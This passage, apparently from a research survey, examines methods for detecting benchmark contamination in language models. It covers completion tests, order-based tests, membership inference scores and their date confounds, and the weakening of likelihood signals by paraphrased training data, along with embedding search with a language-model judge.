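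Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often that happens. He tested seven open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems appeared after all seven models, so any match on those must be a false alarm. He gave the models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's words and scored their completions in two ways. An exact match had to reproduce the whole ending. ROUGE-L, a looser measure, is based on the longest series of words that the completion and the true ending share in the same order. He counted a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75 as a match.

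On the AIME problems, the 40% and 60% cuts produced no exact matches. After the 80% cut, 8.6% of the completions matched exactly (6.2% for the 2026 problems alone). AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the cut. The baker item has the same weakness, since cutting it after 80% of its words leaves only "How many rolls does she have left?"

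Short endings also inflated the results on MATH-500. Using the looser measure after a 60% cut, Anand flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. He then discounted the endings that models from other families could also produce, which reduced the flagged share of the benchmark from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. The remaining share for Qwen2.5 was nearly the same at all three cuts, which is good evidence that the model remembers part of MATH-500.

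A model that fails to complete an item may still have trained on it. Anand reports that Mingqi Wu and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Anand got exact completions for only 2.6% of the problems from an R1 model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The fine-tuning evidently removed most of the ability to recite the problems, but it is unknown whether it also removed the benefit of having seen them.

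Developers still use tests of this kind as evidence that new benchmarks are clean. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that check chip designs, masked two passages in each of 60 task specifications and asked four models to fill in the gaps. The models recovered between 0% and 5.0% of the passages exactly, and GPT-6 Astra recovered 3.3%. *DVBench* cites this as evidence that the risk of contamination is low. The result makes it unlikely that the models memorised many of the specifications word for word. It would be more convincing if the test had also included passages that the models were known to have trained on, because that would show how many such passages the test catches.

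### Testing the order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of easy text by comparing the likelihood a model assigns to a benchmark in its original order with the likelihood it assigns to shuffled versions. Most benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the original order a higher likelihood. Training on the file may teach a model which item follows which.

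The test divides the benchmark into r groups of neighbouring items. For each group, the tester compares the log-probability of the published order with the average over random shuffles:

sᵢ = log p(group i in published order) − average of log p(group i shuffled)

A t-test then checks whether the average of s₁ to sᵣ is greater than zero. The items are the same in both orders, so their difficulty mostly cancels out. The test therefore has a known false positive rate, unlike the scores for single texts.

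Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, into which they had inserted ten test sets, each a known number of times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had not seen the test set.

| Test set | Copies in training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.462 |
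| MNLI | 10 | 0.00000000002 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.0000000000003 |

All test sets with ten or more copies gave p-values close to zero. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the test first detected some test sets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

The test works only if the training data contained the benchmark file in its published order. If the items arrived one by one, through forum posts or exercise sheets, the model had no order to memorise. The published order must also be arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to leave out at least 14 of the MMLU files because they suspected the order was not. They found little evidence of leaks in existing open models. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on the easier half of ARC, with a p-value of 0.001, which they warn is borderline given how many tests they ran.

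### When the score detects the date

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events, to have texts known to be inside or outside the training data of existing models. They counted articles from before 2017 as seen and articles created after the start of 2023 as unseen, since the models predated the newer articles. On unaltered WikiMIA text, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.68 for plain loss. Zhang and colleagues later reported that Min-K%++ beat Min-K% on WikiMIA by 6 to 10 points.

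Duan and colleagues suspected that such results depended on the choice of unseen texts. They tested the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and comes with held-out documents from the same sources and dates. When they used these documents as the unseen texts, almost every score performed close to guessing. They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The table gives the AUC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

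| Score | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

The model and its training had not changed, and the scores largely reflected how recent an article was. The newer articles used names and phrases that had not existed when the Pile was collected, which made them harder for the model to predict. Only about 14% of their seven-word runs occurred in the Pile, compared with more than 30% for the held-out articles.

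Min-K% seems especially sensitive to differences in article dates. It beats plain loss by 0.039 when the unseen articles are newer than the seen ones and by 0.001 when they are not. Min-K% picks out the least likely tokens, which in an article about a recent event are probably the new names. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they do not attribute the whole difference to dates.

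Differences in content have the same effect. When Duan and colleagues kept only held-out medical papers with little wording in common with the Pile, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780. A benchmark audit can easily go wrong in this way if it compares an old benchmark with newly written questions, which may have a higher loss because of their topics or style.

One safeguard is to test whether a classifier given only the texts, with no output from the model, can tell the two groups apart. Shihab and colleagues ran this check on six of their own comparisons, in which the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora, and all six failed because the classifier could separate the groups.

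Newer scores have not improved detection much. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports results on unaltered text for five models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. Average AUCs range from 0.56 to 0.62 for Min-K%, depending on text length, and from 0.56 to 0.60 for Min-K%++.

### The signal by number of copies

Random assignment removes differences of date and topic between the texts being compared. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to plant in the training data and how often, so the texts they planted zero times are a fair comparison group. The table gives the AUC for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. All the planted copies are exact.

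| Planted text | Score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | Loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMLU questions | Min-K% | 0.529 | 0.626 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMLU questions | Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| MMLU questions | zlib | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Book passages | Loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
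| Book passages | Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Invented biographies | Loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Invented biographies | Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |

Every score performs close to chance when there is one copy in the training data and almost perfectly when there are 64. A single AUC for a membership test therefore means little unless the number of copies is reported with it.

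Min-K% is almost identical to plain loss throughout, which supports the suspicion that its lead on WikiMIA came from the dates. Min-K%++ helps with MMLU questions at 1 to 16 copies. It then gets slightly worse between 64 and 256 copies, which Wei and colleagues found surprising. The formula may explain the decline. If the most likely token has probability q and the others share the rest equally, its z is √((1 − q)/q), which is 2 for q = 0.2 but only 0.1 for q = 0.99. Once a model is nearly certain of a token, further memorisation therefore lowers its score towards zero.

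### Why one exposure leaves so little trace

Pretraining usually makes about one pass over the corpus, so a text that appears there once is used in only one of a very large number of training steps. Duan and colleagues tested models trained for several passes over the same data and found that the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. Earlier research had mostly tested fine-tuned models, often after more than ten passes, and its good results did not hold for pretraining.

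The size of the corpus also matters. Duan and colleagues tested Pythia models at successive points in training, each time on texts the model had just seen. For most of the models, the signal rose during the first few thousand steps, then declined as the model trained on more data and learned to predict unseen text almost as well as text it had seen. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes a similar decline for Min-K%++, which was no better than guessing once training reached 5 billion tokens. Even Hubble's 500 billion tokens are few by commercial standards, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

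Benchmark items may be easier to detect than ordinary text because they look unlike the rest of the corpus. Shi and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on web text mixed with items from several benchmarks. The items became easier to detect as they added more web text, up to 26 million tokens. After one pass over 27 million tokens in total, plain loss reached an average AUC of 0.84 on four benchmarks, and Min-K% reached 0.86. When they instead hid news articles among other news articles, adding more text made detection harder.

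These figures are much higher than Hubble's for a single copy, but the conditions favoured detection. The corpus was tiny, the test came right after training, and the learning rate was high, at 0.0001. At a tenth of that rate, the AUC of Min-K% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

Finally, training on a text can only slightly lower the loss on tokens that the model already predicts well. Perfect memory lowers the loss by at most 0.105 for a token with a probability of 0.9, compared with 2.77 for a token with a probability of 0.0625. Much ordinary text is already easy to predict, partly because so many of its phrases occur elsewhere. In the Pile's held-out medical papers, 41% of seven-word sequences also appear in the training set, so the model has in effect trained on large parts of those papers even though they were held out.

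### Adding up many weak signals

A score that is nearly useless for one item can still reveal that a whole benchmark has leaked, because the small differences add up. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the number of items m that a tester needs to detect a leak four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α · e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that leaked, and e is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation among clean items. If leaked and clean scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines e. For MMLU questions with one copy in Hubble, this conversion gives an e of about 0.10 for plain loss and 0.29 for Min-K%++.

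| Share of the benchmark leaked | Items needed with loss | Items needed with Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | about 600 | about 75 |
| One tenth | about 60,000 | about 7,600 |

Plain loss would probably be enough to show that all 14,042 MMLU test questions had leaked once. Detecting a leak of only a tenth of them with plain loss would take more than four times as many questions as the benchmark contains.

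The calculation assumes that the tester already knows how clean items of the same kind score on the same model, and such items are hard to find when the benchmark is public and the corpus is private. The smaller figures are also rough, since the formula proved unreliable for small numbers of items in all nine settings that passed Shihab and colleagues' validity checks. Audits have also performed poorly in practice, with only 201 of 335 results correct in a 2026 study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues, which Shihab and colleagues cite.

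## Why a change of wording weakens likelihood signals

In the Hubble experiments, the researchers scored exactly the strings that the model had trained on, which is the easiest case for a likelihood test. If a training corpus contains the baker problem only in other words, a tester without the corpus cannot know which words. The tester has to score the benchmark's own wording and hope that a trace remains. A simple argument suggests that the trace will be weak:

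1. Training on a text lowers the loss on its tokens, in the contexts where they appeared.
2. The tester measures the loss on the benchmark's wording, where many of the tokens or their contexts are different.
3. The tester therefore sees only the part of the drop that carries over from one wording to the other.
4. That part is small compared with the ordinary differences in difficulty between items, so exposed and unexposed items get similar scores.

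Training lowers a model's loss on the particular tokens it sees, while the tester scores the benchmark's wording. When the model has trained on a reworded item, experiments are needed to show how much of the drop in loss carries over to the benchmark's wording, and whether that amount is small compared with the spread in difficulty between items.

### The argument in numbers

The original baker item begins "A baker makes 48 rolls", and its full paraphrase begins "Every morning 48 rolls come out of a baker's oven". The table gives invented probabilities for three tokens of the original.

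| Token in the benchmark item | Before training | After training on the original | After training on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| rolls | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Loss over the three tokens | 3.30 | 0.80 | 2.84 |

The paraphrase does not contain "makes", so training on it does not change that word's probability. It does contain "48" and "rolls" in a sentence about a baker, so the model may now give them slightly higher probability, even when different words come before them. Training on the original lowers the loss by 2.50 and training on the paraphrase lowers it by 0.46, a little under a fifth as much.

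The next example also uses invented figures but covers a whole benchmark. Unexposed items have an average loss of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Training on exact copies of an item lowers its loss by 0.6, and training on paraphrases lowers it by 0.1.

| Training text | Average loss on exposed items | AUC | Exposed items caught at a 5% false positive rate |
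|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.4 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Paraphrase | 1.9 | 0.56 | 7% |

The AUC depends on the difference in loss between a random unexposed item and a random exposed one, which averages δ, the drop. Both items vary in difficulty, so the standard deviation of the difference is σ√2, where σ is the standard deviation among items. If losses follow a bell curve, then

AUC = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A drop of 0.6 gives Φ(0.85) = 0.80, and a drop of 0.1 gives Φ(0.14) = 0.56. The formula assumes that every exposed item gets the same drop, which is unrealistic, but it shows that only the ratio of the drop to the spread matters.

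A tester can therefore improve the test without increasing the drop, by reducing the spread, for example by subtracting a reference model's loss. If the subtraction cut the spread from 0.5 to 0.1, the drop of 0.1 would give an AUC of 0.76.

Combining many items also helps, but detecting a drop one sixth as large requires 36 times as many items. By Shihab and colleagues' formula, a tester would need about 155 items from a fully leaked benchmark. Most benchmarks are larger than that, so a tester with comparable clean items could in principle detect a reworded leak of a whole benchmark.

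### Fine-tuning on paraphrased documents

The most direct measurement of how much of the likelihood signal remains after rewording comes from research on copyright. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* whether a membership test could serve as evidence in court if the developer had reworded the disputed texts before training on them.

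The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for three passes over five collections of research papers, medical papers, Wikipedia articles, general web pages and forum discussions. One set of models trained on the original texts, a second on paraphrases that kept headings, citations and code unchanged, and a third on paraphrases that dropped headings and replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders. Three language models wrote the paraphrases, and the results are averaged across them. In every case, the researchers scored the original wording.

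The table gives the range of AUCs across the five collections. These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

| Score | Trained on the originals | Trained on paraphrases | Paraphrases without names, numbers or headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |
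| Plain loss | 0.65–0.71 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Loss divided by a reference model's | 0.84–0.92 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.57–0.63 |

Before fine-tuning, the same tests performed at chance on these texts. A classifier that used only the words of the texts, without the model, also did barely better than chance. Differences in date or topic between the seen and unseen texts therefore cannot explain the results.

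The formula above gives a rough estimate of the carry-over from these AUCs. Averaged over the five collections, the AUC of plain loss corresponds to a signal of 0.62 standard deviations for models trained on the originals and 0.26 for models trained on paraphrases. About 43% of the signal remained after the rewording, and the same calculation for the reference score gives 45%. The two scores differ greatly in strength but lose nearly the same proportion, as expected if the reference model reduces the spread and the rewording reduces the drop.

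The carry-over was larger than the one sixth in the invented example. With 43% carried over, a drop of 0.6 would give an AUC of 0.64 instead of 0.56, which is still weak evidence about any single item. At a 1% false positive rate, the average test detected 4% to 6% of the texts after training on the originals and 2% to 3% after training on paraphrases.

Removing the names, numbers and headings as well reduced the surviving signal to about a fifth. This fits the baker example, where "48" and "rolls" were the tokens that benefited. The names and numbers were only about a tenth of the tokens, and Ertan and colleagues found that removing them without paraphrasing did little to weaken the tests. They matter once the surrounding words have changed, because they are then much of what the two versions still share. But the headings were removed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how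 much each contributed. A paraphrased benchmark item normally keeps its numbers, because the answer depends on them, so the middle column of the table is the better guide to that case.

When the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, the tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after training on paraphrases. This is consistent with the argument, because a larger initial drop leaves more to carry over. In the invented benchmark, a drop of 1.5 with 40% carried over would leave 0.6, enough for an AUC of 0.80. So rewording alone doesn't guarantee a weak signal. The signal also depends heavily on how strongly the model learned the text, and ordinary pretraining leaves a much weaker trace than three passes of full fine-tuning.

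Ertan and colleagues argue that an AUC of this size would still not make good evidence, because a court needs a fixed threshold and rewording shifts the scores. This objection is fair for a verdict on one text but weaker for an audit of a whole benchmark, where the tester can compare average scores.

### What the model keeps when the signal fades

A weaker signal would matter less if the model had also learned less. Ertan and colleagues tested whether it had by asking 325 questions and having three language models grade the answers. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 after training on paraphrases, and 49.1 after training on the stripped paraphrases. They conclude that the paraphrased texts were just as useful to the model as the originals.

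The evidence for this is thin. Fine-tuning on the original texts gained only 1.7 points, so there was little knowledge to lose. On forum discussions, models trained on the stripped paraphrases scored 39.3, lower than the model's 42.1 before fine-tuning.

Accuracy on benchmark items gives better evidence. In Opoku and Banahene's experiments on GSM8K, about three quarters of the gain from a leaked item carried over to new wordings. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that training on reworded benchmark items could raise scores by up to 15% while evading existing detectors.

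The comparison is loose, because these studies used different models and texts. But it makes sense that rewording should affect accuracy less than likelihood. To answer the baker problem, a model needs to recognise the situation and produce "6". It doesn't need to expect "makes" after "A baker", which it would have to do to lower the loss on the benchmark's wording.

### Copies with only a few words changed

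The argument is weakest for lightly edited copies, where most tokens and contexts stay the same. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each passage into its own book. They left one copy unchanged and replaced some of the tokens in the other nine, choosing different positions each time. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the 100 books for one pass. The test divided the model's loss on the original passage by a reference model's loss on the same passage.

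| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy, nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy, nine with 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 |
| One exact copy, nine with 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| One exact copy, nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

The baseline AUC for the edited copies is 0.59 rather than 0.5 because the original was always present. Nine copies with a third of their tokens replaced still raised the AUC to 0.68, and nine with 4% replaced raised it almost as much as nine exact copies did. The model had combined overlapping fragments from different copies into a memory of the original, which is why the researchers call this mosaic memory.

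N-gram overlap behaves differently. When Shilov and colleagues spread eight replacements evenly through each copy instead of placing them at random, the longest run that any two copies shared fell from 42 tokens to 22, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.840 to 0.834. Memorisation depended on how much text the copies shared in total, whereas an n-gram filter depends on unbroken runs of shared text. A likelihood test can therefore detect fuzzy duplicates that an n-gram filter has missed, if the model has seen enough of them.

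In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) later compared how much edited and exact copies raise the AUC. They first measured how the AUC rises with the number of exact copies. Then they found how many exact copies would produce the same AUC as a given set of edited ones, and divided that number by the size of the set. A result of 1 means an edited copy contributes as much as an exact one, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

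| Change to each copy | Value of one edited copy |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| One random token inserted after every token | 0.21 |

The replacement figures give the range between Gemma-2B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two of the four models tested, and the insertion figures are for GPT-Neo alone. The last row is striking because no two neighbouring tokens of the original remained next to each other. The context that training links to a token must include more than the words just before it, which is one reason some of the signal survives a paraphrase.

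We can use these values to roughly estimate the effect of heavier rewording. Suppose a corpus contains an MMLU question 16 times, each time with half of its tokens replaced. The 16 copies would be equivalent to two or three exact ones. Four exact copies gave plain loss an AUC of 0.628 in the largest Hubble model, so its AUC with the reworded copies would be below about 0.63. This estimate combines results from different models and kinds of training, and may be very inaccurate. Many paraphrases also share less than half of their tokens with the original.

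Shilov and colleagues also tested whether shared meaning adds to the effect of shared tokens. In one comparison, they replaced tokens either with words that were likely in that position according to a language model or with random ones. If the model stored the meaning of a passage, the plausible replacements should have strengthened its memorisation much more than the random ones, but they strengthened it only slightly more. Results for paraphrased passages were similar, and the researchers conclude that memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens. In the 2024 version of the paper, they had taken a similar difference as a sign that coherent meaning was important.

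The later reading supports the argument, but the comparison is not a clean test of meaning because a likely word is not necessarily a synonym. Changing 48 to 50 in "A baker makes 48 rolls", for example, leaves the sentence just as plausible but changes the problem. The passages were also artificial text with no question to answer, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well a model remembers the solution to a reworded problem.

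### Scoring only the answer

A paraphrase changes the question's wording but not its answer, so a test could measure only the probability that the model gives to "6" after reading the baker problem. Training on any version of the problem might raise that probability.

Skill at arithmetic can raise the probability a model gives to a correct answer, just as memorising the answer can. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a high probability whenever it has memorised the answer or can work it out, and a low one otherwise. If it can solve 60% of unexposed items, an exposed item outranks an unexposed one in 40% of comparisons and ties with it in the other 60%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.70. If the model can solve 90% of unexposed items, the AUC is only 0.55. Any threshold that catches the exposed items also flags every item the model can solve without having seen it. The test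 therefore gets worse as models improve, although leaks also have less room to raise the models' scores.

Liang and colleagues tested such scores as baselines for their own detector. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on variants of items from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. They then scored the original answers, given the question. The table shows the range of AUCs across the four models.

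| Benchmark and training | Perplexity | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, all weights, one pass | 0.54–0.56 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Omni-MATH, LoRA, ten passes | 0.54–0.57 | 0.56–0.57 | 0.61–0.65 |
| SuperGPQA, all weights, one pass | 0.51–0.52 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.42–0.46 |
| SuperGPQA, LoRA, ten passes | 0.37–0.50 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.36–0.46 |

These figures need caution. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so both put the items in the same order, and AUC depends only on that order. The two should have identical AUCs if they cover the same tokens. Liang and colleagues say both cover the original answer given the prompt, yet for SuperGPQA after one pass they report AUCs of about 0.52 for one and 0.41 for the other. Either the two scores covered different text or at least one column is wrong. In the LoRA runs on Omni-MATH, the two nearly agree, as they should.

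A test that finds no signal has an AUC of about 0.5, whereas an AUC of 0.40 means that the test ranks a random unexposed item as more suspicious than a random exposed one 60% of the time. Reversing the rule, so that a high loss counts as suspicious, would raise the AUC to 0.60. But a tester has no reason to reverse the rule in advance, and doing so would have made the results on Omni-MATH worse.

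One possible cause is that training on a variant makes the original answer less likely. Some variants had new numbers and therefore a different answer, and a model that learned the variant's answer might assign less probability to the original one. But new numbers should matter most in mathematics, and the low AUCs occurred on SuperGPQA.

Alternatively, the exposed SuperGPQA items may have had a higher loss from the start. If the two groups differed in difficulty or answer length, the AUC could have been 0.40 before any training. Scoring both groups with the model before fine-tuning, as Ertan and colleagues did for their documents, would distinguish this from an effect of training. The AUCs fell further below 0.5 in the ten-pass runs, which suggests that training played some part, though those runs also used a different fine-tuning method.

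The direction and size of the signal appear to have varied between the two benchmarks, so a test threshold set on Omni-MATH would have been useless or misleading on SuperGPQA. The results don't give a reliable estimate of how much rewording weakened the signal, because the same tables contain no models trained on exact copies.

### Rewording the text that the tester scores

All of these experiments changed the training text and scored the original. Other experiments trained on the original and scored a paraphrase. If the same share of the drop carries over in both directions, the signal should weaken in much the same way.

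In one experiment, rewording did not weaken the likelihood signal. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced PETAL, a test for models that do not reveal their token probabilities. At each position in a text, PETAL asks the model for its next token and measures how close that token is in meaning to the real one. It uses this closeness to estimate the real token's probability, then calculates an approximate perplexity from the estimates.

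He et al. ran PETAL and five other tests on WikiMIA, the collection of old and new Wikipedia articles, and on a paraphrased version of it. For four models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, no test's AUC changed by more than about 0.01. They suggest that PETAL's AUC changes little because the test uses the meaning of tokens, which paraphrasing hardly alters.

That cannot be the full explanation, because plain perplexity held up equally well. Its AUC on the paraphrased articles was 0.64 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.60 for OPT-6.7B, the same as on the originals. Perplexity measures the probability of exact tokens, not their meaning. If the AUC had come from memory of particular wording, paraphrasing should have lowered it.

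The dates of the articles explain the result better. WikiMIA's unseen articles are newer than its seen ones, and a paraphrase keeps the new names that make the unseen articles hard to predict. Duan and colleagues tested a Pythia model of the same size and found that plain loss on Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.675 with such a gap in dates and 0.514 without it. The 0.64 that He and colleagues found is close to the 0.675.

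Duan and colleagues also found that, for their largest model, a plain-loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of newer articles wrongly flagged 9.8% of unseen articles from the same period as the training data. A threshold set on newer articles therefore mostly separates old articles from new ones.

Dates may not explain all of PETAL's result. Wikipedia text is widely copied, and a model may have seen the older articles in several wordings, which would make its memory of them less dependent on any one wording. But the result is still poor evidence that likelihood tests can find reworded benchmark items.

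An experiment by Duan and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They took texts from the Pile that the models had trained on and either replaced about 5% of the tokens with words that fit the context or had GPT-4 paraphrase the whole text. They then set thresholds that flagged 10% of unaltered, unseen texts and counted how many of the changed training texts were also flagged.

| Change to the training text | Research papers, loss | Research papers, reference model | Wikipedia, loss | Wikipedia, reference model |
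|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens replaced | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4 paraphrase | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The tests classified nearly all of the paraphrases as unseen, flagging far fewer than 10% as seen. That rate is too low to be strong support for the claim that rewording destroys the signal. If rewording had erased every trace of memory, the tests should have flagged about 10% of the paraphrases, as they would with unseen text.

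The paraphrases must therefore have differed from natural text in some other way. Texts with very low loss often contain stock phrases and repeated passages, and paraphrasing probably breaks these up. GPT-4's style may also be less predictable for models trained on the Pile.

Rewording also had almost no signal to weaken. For the largest model, a threshold that flagged 1% of unseen Wikipedia texts flagged only 0.7% of the unaltered texts from the training set.

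Random replacements had an even stronger effect. Duan and colleagues replaced one token with a random one in passages of up to 200 words, and plain loss then flagged none of the changed passages, even at the 10% threshold. The formula for loss makes this result hard to explain, because one unlikely token changes the average very little. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum of negative log-probabilities, which raises the average by only about 0.05 in a passage of 260 tokens.

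Both experiments therefore measured something in addition to memory. Duan and colleagues compared machine paraphrases with natural text, while He and colleagues compared articles from different periods. A fairer experiment would paraphrase the seen and unseen texts in the same way and draw both from the same period. It would also need a model trained on the texts often enough for the tests to work on the original wording. The Hubble models meet this training requirement, and because their texts were randomly assigned, the seen and unseen texts should not differ systematically in date.

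## Tests that do not depend on exact wording

If the training corpus is open, a tester can find reworded items by comparing texts by meaning. If it is closed, the tester can check which questions the model gets right, or how much its answers vary, instead of the probability it gives to the benchmark's exact wording.

### Embedding search with a language-model judge

Yang and colleagues proposed the method that Spiesberger and colleagues later used on Olmo 3's data. It uses embeddings to find the training texts closest in meaning to each benchmark item, then has a strong language model judge whether each text poses the same problem as the item.

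Comparing embeddings takes little compute but is imprecise, while a language model is more precise but takes far too much compute to run on every pair. The Olmo 3 search covered about 350 million texts. Comparing each of them with all 468 CodeForces problems would have taken 164 billion judgements, so the language model was given at most 500 candidates per problem, 100 from each of five datasets, for a total of 234,000 pairs.

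Yang and colleagues tested the method on the same 200-pair sets where the 10-gram test had found no reworded items. They compared it with a plain embedding search that flags every pair with a similarity above 0.5. The table gives F1 scores.

| MMLU subject and change | English embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | Embeddings plus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra, reworded | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
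| Abstract algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, reworded | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, reworded | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

The judge never scores very poorly, though it isn't the best in every row, while each embedding search scores very poorly in at least one. On HumanEval, the judge scored between 0.974 and 0.995, including on programs translated into C and JavaScript, where the embedding searches fell to between 0.44 and 0.79.

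The judge raised no false alarms on the MMLU pairs, so its F1 of 0.94 means it missed about 11 of the 100 reworded sociology questions.

The unrelated pairs were random, which makes that clean record less impressive. Two random history questions rarely resemble each other, but in real use the judge is given only the closest matches in the corpus, and many of these are similar questions with different answers.

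### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

The judge is needed because no single similarity threshold separates duplicates from other questions. Yang and colleagues found that the right threshold depends on the subject. At 0.8, the search works for abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, it flags many unrelated algebra questions, probably because algebra questions share so much vocabulary and phrasing.

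Spiesberger and colleagues used about 128,000 judged pairs to measure how the share of real duplicates rises with similarity. Below a similarity of 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. Even a very strict threshold would flag many texts that are not duplicates and miss all the duplicates that score below it.

Comparing items by meaning does not help much if the threshold is so strict that the filter catches only near-identical meanings. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied an embedding model made for code, with a threshold of 0.8, it removed only 0.2% of the confirmed MBPP duplicates. The 50-character string match from GPT-4 removed 0.27%.

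### How often the judge is wrong

The judge in the Olmo 3 search rarely missed a plain restatement but often missed training tasks that were more general than the test item. False alarms matter more for the prevalence figures, and in every category the judge accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that human annotators labelled as non-duplicates.

These rates are based on few examples. For CodeForces, the annotators labelled 23 pairs of each kind, and the judge classified each pair ten times. Every percentage in the results corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 23, so the repeats added little information. The 30.4% miss rate for more general tasks is seven pairs out of 23, and the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 51%. The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated pairs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%.

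For MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. With 500 unrelated candidates for an item, that rate would produce 22 or 23 false matches, so a count of flagged pairs means little without a second check.

A developer cleaning a corpus can tolerate far more false alarms than a researcher measuring contamination, because each one only removes a harmless text from the training data. For corpus cleaning, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, to imitate the judge. On test sets where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, about 97% of the pairs the models flagged were duplicates according to the judge's labels. The models found 84% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP.

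The precision would be much lower on ordinary text. The CodeForces classifier wrongly flagged three of 384 non-duplicate pairs, or 0.8%. At that rate, if one candidate pair in a thousand were a real duplicate, only about a tenth of the flagged pairs would be real duplicates.

Embedding the searched part of Olmo 3's data took two days. Larger corpora take longer, but a developer only has to embed a corpus once and can reuse the embeddings for every benchmark. The number of judgements grows with the number of benchmark items. At 500 candidates per item, the MMLU test set alone would need about seven million judgements.

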